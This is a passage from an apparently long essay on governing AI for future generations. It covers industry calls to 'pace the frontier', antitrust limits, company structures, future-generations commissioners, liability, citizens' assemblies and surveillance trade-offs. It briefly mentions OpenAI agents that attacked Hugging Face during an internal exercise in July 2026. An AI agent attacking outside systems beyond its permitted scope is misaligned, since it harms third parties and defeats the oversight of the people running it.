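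Both motives probably mattered, but the companies' behavior does not reveal how much each mattered, because both called for the same precautions. The two motives would call for different precautions if the harm took decades to appear, if victims could not trace it to a particular model, or if the damage were larger than the company could pay. A company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than that to lawsuits, even if it causes $10 trillion of damage. Fear of liability is therefore least reliable against the dangers that most worry advocates of long-term governance.

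### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, AI company employees called for coordination in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei took up the idea on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI systems were beginning to help build their successors, and that safety work was falling further behind. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he did not want to halt training but proposed three steps:

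1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Evaluators could make conditional restraint more practical by showing each company whether its rivals were keeping their promises. They would have an advantage over the nuclear inspectors that Coe and Vaynman studied, because a company that lets evaluators in may expose its trade secrets but does not risk a military attack.

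Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would not prevent accidents during training, which is when September's successor to the July attack began. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

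Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Such a delay can work when the company's own model is the problem, but it doesn't stop a competitor from going ahead.

Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei had given Beijing some grounds for suspicion, because he wants a slowdown only if China cannot use it to overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports tighter controls on chip sales to China.

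Most of the progress since September has been on outside checks, such as the auditors promised in the White House Accord. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that earns $200 million a year from a company has a reason not to upset it, which is a familiar problem with financial auditors. Thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that Amodei has published a second essay that lists five minimum elements for legislation and opposes broad preemption of state laws.

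### When cooperation is illegal

Companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking US antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, prosecutors or private plaintiffs could treat such a pact as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

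Antitrust regulators have good reason to distrust agreements between competitors to hold back a technology, because these can harm the public as well as protect it. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting the charge.

Good intentions are not enough to defend an agreement that limits competition. An American engineers' society once banned competitive bidding, arguing that engineers who competed on price would do dangerously poor work. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society, explaining that courts may weigh an agreement's effects on competition but may not accept the argument that competition itself is bad for public safety. AI companies that defended a pacing agreement by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous would face the same objection.

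The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research ventures and can reduce the damages their members face, but it gives less protection to companies that agree to limit their research. Companies have more freedom to share safety findings, pause independently, or ask lawmakers for a rule that binds everyone. Congress could also exempt specific safety agreements from antitrust law if the government supervises them.

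The American Conservative objects that pacing would create a cartel, because new companies would struggle to afford compliance and the leaders would keep their position. Stigler described this danger, which is most serious if the leaders write the limits themselves. A rule that applied only above a high level of capability would spare most small companies, but it could still stop a challenger from catching up. A government regulator could take that risk into account, although the leading companies would lobby it too.

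### Companies designed to resist profit

OpenAI and Anthropic both have unusual structures meant to protect their missions from investors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors and initially held about a quarter of the shares. Its safety committee can stop a model's release. But the foundation's wealth depends heavily on the company's success, so a costly delay would leave it less money for charity.

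OpenAI's earlier structure failed a test in November 2023. The nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not use it without risking the company.

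Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the board. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. The trust did not prevent the end of the pause pledge. The policy requires the board to consult the trust about changes, but not to get its approval. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trustees the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

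As AI companies grow, they have more to lose by restraining themselves. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft prospectus, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Going public could help safety by forcing the companies to disclose more about their risks, but it would also add investors who paid a high price expecting rapid growth. In Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance profit against their company's public purpose, but members of the public cannot.

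## Do institutions designed to protect the future work?

People who are not yet born cannot vote, sue or give money to a campaign. Reformers have tried to protect them by changing existing institutions, and different reforms address different obstacles.

| Obstacle | Remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Future people have no voice | An official or group that speaks for them | The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales |
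| Politicians need to win the next election | An agency that makes decisions without ministers | Independent central banks |
| Governments don't look far ahead | Regular reports and committees on long-term trends | Finland's Committee for the Future |
| Companies don't pay for later harm | Liability and compulsory insurance | European product liability law |

### Commissioners for future generations

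Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. Its only commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, could demand information and attach his opinion to any bill. According to the World Future Council (2016), a foundation that promotes such bodies, he could also initiate bills. His most important power was the right to enough time to prepare an opinion, which let him delay legislation. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes his warning that a commissioner who caused delays risked "drawing antagonism from all sides". He rarely used this power, and only behind the scenes. The commission still ended in 2006, after one term. Members of the Knesset complained about its cost and its authority to interfere in their work.

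In 2008 Hungary's parliament elected the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp as ombudsman for future generations. He could investigate complaints and intervene in court cases about the environment. In 2011 Viktor Orbán's government, which had a two-thirds majority, adopted a new constitution that merged the separate ombudsmen into one office. From 2012 the advocate for future generations was only a deputy, who had to ask the general ombudsman to open an investigation.

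Wales has kept its Future Generations Commissioner for ten years. The Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies, such as councils and health boards, to meet present needs without compromising those of later generations. The commissioner advises them but cannot enforce the law. The commissioner's strongest power is to conduct a formal review, in which a public body must supply evidence and respond to recommendations but may reject them. The Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, counted only two such reviews in *Fit for the Future?* (2026), both by the first commissioner, Sophie Howe. Her successor, Derek Walker, has since added a third, called Project Ynni ("energy" in Welsh) (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, *Section 20 Review*, 2026).

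The courts have not made the Act any stronger. The commissioner's understanding, as quoted in the Caerphilly Observer, was that judges had refused permission for each of the few attempts to use it in judicial review. The commissioner's office also receives only about £1.6 million a year to influence almost £30 billion of public spending, or roughly five pence for every £1,000.

It is hard to tell what the commissioner has achieved. In 2019 the Welsh first minister, Mark Drakeford, canceled a motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. Howe had campaigned against it, but Drakeford cited the cost as well as the environmental damage. In a written answer to the Senedd, *WQ98173* (2026), the Welsh Government credited the commissioner's reviews with changing how public bodies work. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the committee it was unclear whether the reviews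 had led to any change.

The auditor general for Wales gave a more independent assessment in 2025. He found that the Act was influencing long-term planning and daily decisions, but "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". He asked the government to find ways to encourage spending on prevention, and Walker recommended reserving money for it. The government rejected both recommendations, mainly because it wanted local bodies to control their own budgets. Even so, Moritz von Knebel ranked the Welsh commissioner first in a 2023 comparison of institutions for future generations in several countries, so the standard among them is low.

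AI data centers are now testing the commissioner's influence. *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* (Price, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Walker asked the government to stop approving them until it had national guidance and safeguards. Eleven days later a minister announced talks about building one on a former coal mine (Shipton, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*). Ministers did take over the decision on a disputed data center in Cardiff, but that was ten days before Walker's call was published, and *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government* (Shipton, 2026) lists flood risk, energy policy and public controversy among their reasons.

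The United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024. It asks governments to consider later generations in their decisions, but it is not binding. The General Assembly plans to review progress in 2028. The declaration also took note of a plan for a special envoy, which Price still describes as a proposal in *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow*.

### Asking people to imagine the future

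In a Japanese research program called Future Design, ordinary people speak for later generations. In a 2017 experiment by Kamijo, Saijo and colleagues, each group of three students represented a generation. The first group could share either 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. If it took the larger sum, both amounts fell by 900 yen for the next group, which then faced the same choice. Five groups that always took the larger sum would receive 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0 yen, a total of 9,000. If all five took the smaller sum, each would receive 2,700 yen, a total of 13,500.

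When the researchers asked one of a group's three members to represent later generations, 60% of groups held back, compared with 28% when all three members spoke for themselves. The representative had no extra vote or information, so the difference came from what the group discussed.

The town of Yahaba in northern Japan tried a similar method with residents. Some groups planned as if they were living in 2060, then negotiated with groups representing the present. Hara and colleagues reported in 2019 that more than half of the measures they agreed on came from the groups representing 2060.

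These results are promising, but participants asked to speak for the future can also get a hint of what the researchers hope to see. Holding back cost each student only 300 yen, and the students knew exactly how their choice would affect the next group. Someone speaking for 2060 in a debate about AI would have to guess what people will want then and which of today's decisions will matter to them.

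### Committees that look ahead

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members, all MPs, study long-term trends and the effects of new technologies. Once each electoral term, the government submits a report on the future, and the committee prepares parliament's response. It does not normally handle bills. The political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio examined its work in 2020 and found that it had little direct influence on legislation.

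Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, wants Wales to have a committee for the future modeled on those in Finland and Lithuania (Business News Wales, *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'*). Welsh ministers must already publish a report on future trends within a year of each election (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, *Cymru Can The Long View*, 2026). The Scottish Parliament decided to replace Scotland's Futures Forum, a separate company, with a service inside the parliament (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, *Senedd for Future Generations*, 2026).

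These institutions could reduce the ignorance that Collingridge described if they notice a danger while a technology is still easy to change. They do little when a government already knows about a danger and has political reasons to ignore it. Members of a parliamentary committee, like other politicians, have to win the next election, but lobbyists have less reason to pressure a committee that handles no bills. Having no bills to handle may help the committee think freely, though it also limits what the committee can change.

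### Giving decisions to independent agencies

A government that cannot trust itself to keep a promise can give the decision to someone else, as many have done with interest rates. A central banker with a secure job and a duty to keep inflation low has less reason than a politician to create the pre-election boom that Nordhaus described, so people are more likely to believe the banker's promise of low inflation.

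In 1997 the British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, but elected politicians still set the inflation target. Anyone can check whether the bank is meeting that target, and if inflation misses it by more than one percentage point, the bank's governor must explain why in a public letter.

The economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 developed countries from 1955 to 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no clear loss of growth or jobs. But this does not prove that independence lowered inflation. The economist Adam Posen argued that countries with a strong financial sector opposed to inflation tended to have both low inflation and independent central banks.

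An agency for AI would be much harder to judge than a central bank. Inflation is a single number that statisticians publish every month, while the safe and beneficial use of AI involves jobs, privacy, security, scientific progress and the risk of disaster. Experts can estimate how a rule would affect each of these, but they have no special authority to decide how much privacy is worth giving up for better medicine.

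Even an agency whose only goal is preventing disasters would be hard to hold to account. Suppose a good agency keeps the yearly chance of a disaster at 1% and a bad one lets it rise to 2%. The chance of five years without a disaster is 95% under the good agency (0.99^5) and 90% under the bad one (0.98^5), so after five quiet years the public would have almost no evidence about which kind it had. Delegation should work better for narrow tasks with visible results, such as checking whether a developer has run the required tests.

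### Making companies pay for later harm

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, even if their managers don't care about the future. Suppose an AI product has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of damage, and a $3 million safety measure would reduce that chance to 0.2%. The measure would benefit society, since it prevents $4 million of expected damage. The company's incentive to adopt it depends on how much it could be made to pay for the damage.

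| | Expected cost to the company without the measure | Expected cost with the measure | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can pay for all the damage | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| It has only $100 million | $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |
| It has $100 million but must insure the full risk | $5 million | $1 million | $4 million |

A company with only $100 million would skip the measure because it cannot lose more than it owns. The legal scholar Steven Shavell called such companies "judgment proof" in 1986. Compulsory insurance solves the problem in this example, as long as the insurer can see whether the company has taken the measure and lowers the premium if it has.

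Insurers can run out of money too. They have no long record of AI accidents to base premiums on, and one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some business policies. Governments can cover what insurers refuse, as the United States did for nuclear reactors, but then the company no longer bears the full risk.

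Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a partial solution in 2024. Courts would award punitive damages against companies for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. If one in a thousand such accidents would cause $1 trillion of damage, a company would owe an extra $1 billion for each ordinary accident. Companies would pay while they still exist, but a court would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that has never happened. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the compensation.

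Harm that takes decades to appear is a further problem. The American company Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of lawsuits from people who had fallen ill long after exposure to its asbestos. The European Union's new product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026 and do not require victims to prove the company was careless. But claims usually expire ten years after the sale, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

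The European Commission also proposed a law to help people harmed by AI prove their cases. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed European experts in mid-2024 and found that they still considered this or a similar law important. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected people to hear from experts, discuss a problem and recommend what to do. The members do not have to win an election or please donors, so they may find it easier to support a policy with early costs. In Ireland, 80% of an assembly's members said in 2017 that they would pay higher taxes on activities that release a lot of carbon.

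Citizens' assemblies have influenced governments most when a clear decision followed. An Irish assembly recommended legal abortion, and 66% of voters approved the necessary constitutional change in a 2018 referendum. In France, 150 citizens made 149 climate proposals in 2020. President Macron promised to put forward all but three unchanged, but the government later weakened or dropped many. The citizens gave the government's response an average score of 3.3 out of 10.

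In early 2024, Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI made up of 60 randomly selected people. In 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced a forum where members of the public would discuss AI agents, with companies including Meta and Microsoft taking part. Companies may learn from such a forum, but nothing obliges them to follow its advice. The experts surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues wanted more participation in European AI policy but thought it was much less likely than desirable. One argued that it was even more important to decide where the public's views would feed into policy.

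### Is democracy too slow for AI?

In 81% of the answers to the same survey, respondents rated it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years. The sample was small and selective. The researchers invited 203 people, received 22 responses in the first round, and heard from only two people in industry.

In January 2026 the Pentagon tried to move faster by ordering that its forces be able to use the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, according to Enow, in *The 30-Day problem*. Enow accepts that authoritarian governments can act more quickly but argues that open debate exposes mistakes. Her example is Chinese COVID-tracking apps that wrongly confined people who had little chance to challenge the result.

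Her suggestions include laws that set the required level of safety and let developers decide how to reach it. Expert bodies could make technical decisions within limits set by legislators, and temporary rules could let companies test new products under supervision, in what is called a regulatory sandbox. Some of the European experts doubted that sandboxes would achieve much. They considered enforcement more important, and 84% said giving regulators enough resources was important for keeping the rules up to date.

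The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can change this number faster than a new law could, though the European Parliament and the member governments have at least three months to object. This procedure suits a technical threshold better than a decision about which uses of AI to forbid, because a wrong number is easy to correct and choosing one involves fewer conflicts over values.

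Lawmaking is also slow partly by choice. The EU took more than three years to turn the AI Act proposal into law, but only about eight months to adopt the amendments that delayed some of its main duties. A faster procedure can help companies that want weaker rules as much as people who want stronger ones.

### Can these institutions survive a hostile government?

A parliament that creates an institution can usually abolish it. The officials in Israel and Hungary who could obstruct other people's plans lost their powers within about five years. Finland's committee and the Welsh commissioner have much weaker powers and have lasted much longer. Two academics, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop, cited Israel when they warned the Senedd committee against making a commissioner too powerful. But four cases cannot establish a general rule. Orbán's government also weakened many other checks on its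 power, so a Hungarian ombudsman with weaker powers might have lasted no longer.

Powerful institutions can survive if people who benefit from them have the means to defend them. In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, while demanding lower interest rates. She sued, and the courts let her stay in office while they considered the case. A government that takes control of its central bank also risks frightening investors, who may charge it more to borrow. Future generations cannot put such pressure on a government, so the institutions that protect them need supporters who are alive today. In Wales these include some businesses, such as a seaweed farm that used the Well-being of Future Generations Act to appeal successfully against a short-term license.

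A government can also weaken an institution without abolishing it. A change in accounting rules means the Welsh commissioner can no longer save money from one year to pay for a review in the next. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee recommended that parliament, not ministers, appoint and fund the commissioner, and that the government consider letting the commissioner take public bodies to court. Parliamentary funding would make it harder for ministers to punish criticism by cutting the budget, though a majority in parliament could still repeal the Act.

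Governments at least have to repeal laws in public. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 sets legal limits on emissions years in advance and created an independent committee to advise on them. The Conservative Party supported the law at the time but promised in October 2025 to repeal it if it returned to power. Voters and companies that had planned around the limits therefore had years to object.

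A constitutional duty can constrain a government even after the office meant to defend it has been weakened. Hungary's new constitution weakened the ombudsman but required the state to preserve natural resources for future generations. In 2018 the Constitutional Court relied on this duty to block a law that would have let people drill wells without a permit, although Orbán's party had chosen most of the judges.

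## Should a politics of the long-term common good be the aim?

An institution can plan for the long term and still be a bad idea. It might need powers that no free country should grant, block inventions that would have saved lives, or serve one group's idea of a good future. Some critics who raise these worries think democracies are too weak to protect the future, while others fear what a stronger government would do.

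### Would a tyranny do better?

In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that traditional ethics was no longer adequate because rules such as "love thy neighbor" concern people who are alive at the same time, while technology can now harm people in the distant future. He proposed a rule for governments: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." But he doubted that elected governments could follow it, because officials answer only to interests that already exist.

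Jonas went further in his 1979 book *The Imperative of Responsibility*. Assuming that humanity was heading for ecological catastrophe, he asked which kind of state could make people consume less. He wondered whether a Marxist state without utopian promises might do better than a liberal one, and considered a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" and even mass deception. *Hans Jonas' Vision of Responsible Politics for the Technological Civilization* concludes that his ethics leads toward defending total government control.

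Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, reads these passages as warnings. Jonas wanted people to imagine the worst outcomes to discover what they most want to protect. Dinneen thinks the tyranny is one of those outcomes, meant to persuade people to cut back while they still have a choice. This is a generous reading, but Jonas did hope the "grim truth" might inspire people without any lie.

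Whatever he intended, his argument about the missing lobby applies to dictatorships too, since the unborn cannot overthrow a dictator either. Mancur Olson made a better case for autocracy in 1993. A ruler who expects to stay in power for decades has a reason to invest in the country, because he will tax its future income. But his interest lasts only as long as he expects to rule, and a ruler who fears a coup may plan no further ahead than a politician facing an election.

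The evidence gives little support to the idea that autocrats are more farsighted. In *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term*, Millemaci (2025) combined several indicators that a farsighted, benevolent ruler would care about and a selfish one might not. The best autocracies did not stand out on this measure, though they should have if autocracy were a gamble worth taking, even if the average one did badly. Millemaci attributes the rapid growth of some autocracies mainly to the regimes' self-interest.

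Jamie McQuilkin's *Doing Justice to the Future* (2018) ranks countries on measures such as forest loss, carbon footprint, savings and the number of pupils per teacher. The sustainability charity FDSD reports that in an updated version, 21 of the 25 highest-scoring countries were democracies and 21 of the 25 lowest were autocracies. But democracies also tend to be richer, which makes it easier to pay for schools and to save. *Democracy, electoral systems and emissions* found that democracies tend to have lower emissions than other countries, but that a country's emissions do not fall in the same way when it becomes more democratic. Something other than elections must explain part of the gap. Some rich democracies may also look cleaner than they are because they import goods from dirtier factories abroad.

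These comparisons show that a country would take a large risk for an uncertain benefit if it gave up elections for the sake of later generations, though they do not show that democracies do enough for the future. Egorov and Sonin (2026) observe in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* that many dictatorships end up making a series of disastrous decisions. Citizens who had handed power to Jonas's tyrant would have no peaceful way to remove him if his insights turned out to be wrong.

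### The cost of too much caution

Jonas worried that governments would do too little. Economists of the public choice school, which James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock helped found with *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), worry about what governments do when they act. They assume that officials, like companies and consumers, pursue their own interests. This can lead to regulatory capture, or to the excessive caution that AI Impacts described, in which regulators refuse useful things to avoid blame.

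Nuclear power is a good test because researchers can estimate how much harm the alternative did. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, mostly by replacing coal. In 2017 Peter Lang estimated that reactors could have prevented up to 9.5 million more deaths if they had kept getting cheaper and spreading as fast as they did before the 1970s. That is an upper limit, since few technologies keep up their early pace for forty years, but even a tenth of it, 950,000 deaths, would be a terrible result of delay.

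It is harder to say how much of the delay was the regulators' fault. Building costs rose steeply in the United States but fell in South Korea, so reactors did not have to become more expensive. American safety rules and falling productivity on building sites each explain part of the increase. American utilities also canceled dozens of reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island, partly because demand for electricity had grown more slowly than they expected. Public choice economists can point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bills applicants by the hour for reviewing their designs, which does little to encourage speed. In 2024, when the commission was 50 years old, Congress told it not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily and cut the hourly rate for advanced reactors.

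Germany's experience fits the public choice account less well, because a self-serving agency did not cause its nuclear shutdowns. In 2011, months after extending the lives of the country's reactors, Angela Merkel's government shut eight of them following the Fukushima accident in Japan. Many voters wanted the reactors closed, and an important state election was two weeks away when Merkel ordered the first shutdowns. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the shutdowns cost between 3 and 8 billion euros a year, mostly because fossil fuel plants ran more and their pollution killed people.

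Nuclear history is therefore good evidence that caution can kill people, and weaker evidence that bureaucrats are to blame. It doesn't count against aiming at the long-term common good, because people who die from coal smoke are part of the public too. A government that considered the harm from too much caution as well as from too little would probably have built more reactors. Jonas's advice to give prophecies of doom priority over prophecies of bliss could lead a government to consider only the harm from too little. But his absolute prohibition covered gambles with the existence or essence of humanity, and risking a reactor accident is not such a gamble.

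### Preparing for surprises

Counting both kinds of mistake requires some idea of how likely each is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that nobody has a sound basis for such estimates about AI. There is no record of similar events from which to calculate how often advanced AI destroys civilizations, and no established theory from which to deduce it.

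Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around them. Narayanan and Kapoor treat inventing better AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate processes. Invention can be fast, but hospitals, courts and businesses adopt products slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This gives society time to notice problems and respond.

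They therefore advise governments to make society resilient, meaning better able to withstand and recover from harm, instead of restricting who may build powerful models. To reduce AI-written phishing emails, for example, they favor strengthening email filters over trying to stop models from writing persuasive messages, since a model cannot detect whether an email is part of a fraud. They also favor incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose limiting advanced AI to a few licensed developers, because such limits would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power. If everyone depended on a few models, a single flaw could also affect everyone. Much of this resembles Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

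Slow adoption protects people from products, but not from accidents that happen before release. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal exercise, so the harm occurred without any hospital or business adopting them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that this was a familiar kind of security failure, that Hugging Face detected it, and that both companies have since repaired weaknesses. Resilience worked in that case because the damage was limited, but it offers much less protection if people cannot recover from the first serious failure.

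Unpredictability also supports more than one policy. Jonas thought that not knowing the consequences was itself a reason for restraint. Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a reason to avoid drastic measures that could do harm if the danger never comes. The better policy depends on whether it would be easier to reverse the effects of too little restraint or of unnecessary drastic measures.

Choosing resilience does not avoid the political problem either. Email filters, spare hospital capacity and backup power systems all cost money before anyone needs them, and the voters Healy and Malhotra studied did not reward such preparation. A government that cannot plan beyond the next election will neglect resilience as well as control.

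### Whose common good?

Jonas thought that before asking which institution should represent the future, we should ask what knowledge of the good it should act on. "And here is where I get stuck," he admitted. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had argued in 1942 that there is "no such thing as a uniquely determined common good" that everyone could be brought to agree on by reasoned argument. People want different things, and even those who share a goal such as health may disagree about vaccination.

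Debates about AI's future offer plenty of support for Schumpeter's view. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare three influential texts on the subject. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity by default, puts survival first and wants governments to halt or strictly control development. The investor Marc Andreessen hopes for endless growth and sees regulation as a threat to it. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants marginalized communities to help shape technology and to be free to refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each view narrows the policies people consider, though one text per group cannot show how many people hold that view. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose another ideal, "enough for all within planetary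 boundaries" instead of growth, with AI as a shared resource and caps on resource use.

People can often agree on a rule without agreeing on what makes life good. The countries that phased out CFCs included monarchies, communist states and liberal democracies. Jonas offered a reason in his 1979 book: "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want." But people can also disagree about what to avoid. The institute that fears extinction and the investor who fears stagnation would each regard the other's policy as a disaster.

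A more modest aim is to leave later generations able to choose for themselves. This rules out extinction and permanent dictatorship, but leaves growth, equality and the pace of innovation to ordinary politics. Like Leo XIV's definition of the common good, it concerns the conditions for a good life rather than one particular way of living. People would still disagree about how much to give up today to keep those choices open.

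### Distant dangers and present harms

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that focusing on extinction because nobody wants it may still favor some people's concerns over others'. They wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* as a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, which investigates harm from automated systems. They agree that future people matter and that AI poses long-term risks, but they criticize longtermism, which they define as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions, and especially its reliance on expected values.

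Suppose a research program and a hospital cost the same. The hospital would save 10,000 lives. The program would slightly reduce the chance of human extinction, and 10 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. If the program lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, it saves 10 million lives on average, a thousand times as many as the hospital. If it lowers the chance by one in ten billion, it saves only 1,000, and the hospital is the better choice. Nobody can measure the difference between those two probabilities. Loi and colleagues call such calculations false precision and add that they tend to leave out rights and dignity because nobody can quantify them.

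Supporters of work on extreme risks can make their case without counting trillions of future people. About 8 billion people are alive now, so lowering the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by one in a thousand would save 8 million of them on average. Lowering it by one in a million would save 8,000, slightly fewer than the hospital would. The result still depends on an uncertain probability, but no longer on a guess about the size of the future population. This doesn't answer the objection about rights, since many people would refuse to imprison an innocent person however large the expected benefit.

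Loi and colleagues also argue that longtermism suits AI companies, because distant risks do not threaten their business models. Yet OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which dealt mainly with catastrophic harm. In experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments did not measure how foundations spend their money or legislators their time, and the two concerns may compete more for those than for public attention.

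The two sides have more in common than they appear to. Loi and colleagues describe a path from human rights violations to weaker democracy, then to a failure to cooperate, and finally to an inability to deal with existential threats. If they are right, protecting people from unfair automated decisions today is also a long-term policy. The EU's AI Act already covers both hiring software and severe risks from the most powerful models, so a legislature can address both.

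### When protection requires surveillance

Even a government that respects rights might face a danger it could not prevent without violating them, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom explored in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white or gray, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

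Making nuclear weapons takes scarce material and large factories. Bostrom asked what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon at home from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would want to use one, and cities could not survive. He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its present condition. In that condition, states have limited ability to police their citizens in advance and no effective way to solve global collective-action problems.

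Bostrom considered remedies that included far more effective preventive policing and far stronger global governance. To show how far policing might go, he described a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software scans the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behavior. He did not claim that the hypothesis is true or recommend building such a system now, and he acknowledged that it could help a tyrant. But he thought that if a black ball did appear, a world without these powers might not have time to create them.

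Critics fear that such powers would be permanent. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in a 2008 essay, *The Totalitarian Threat*, that totalitarian regimes have weakened partly because their people and leaders could see freer, richer countries abroad. A world government would have no such neighbors, and technology might help its rulers find every dissident. A measure meant to protect future generations would then have taken away their freedom to choose.

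How intrusive controls must be depends largely on how many people could cause the disaster. As long as training a dangerous AI system requires a large data center, inspectors can leave almost everyone alone. As training becomes more efficient, they must watch more people or let more models escape inspection. Early, limited controls may therefore reduce the pressure for harsh ones later, if governments use the time to build defenses. But early controls can also become the first step toward the system critics fear, so they need court oversight, published rules and expiry dates from the start.

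### Many authorities instead of one

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom offered an alternative to putting one authority in charge. She showed that people who share a pasture, fishery or irrigation system often manage it well without a central government or private owners. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 allowed each farmer to send only as many cows to the shared mountain pasture as he could feed through the winter. Neighbors could count the cows, and farmers who broke the rule paid a fine.

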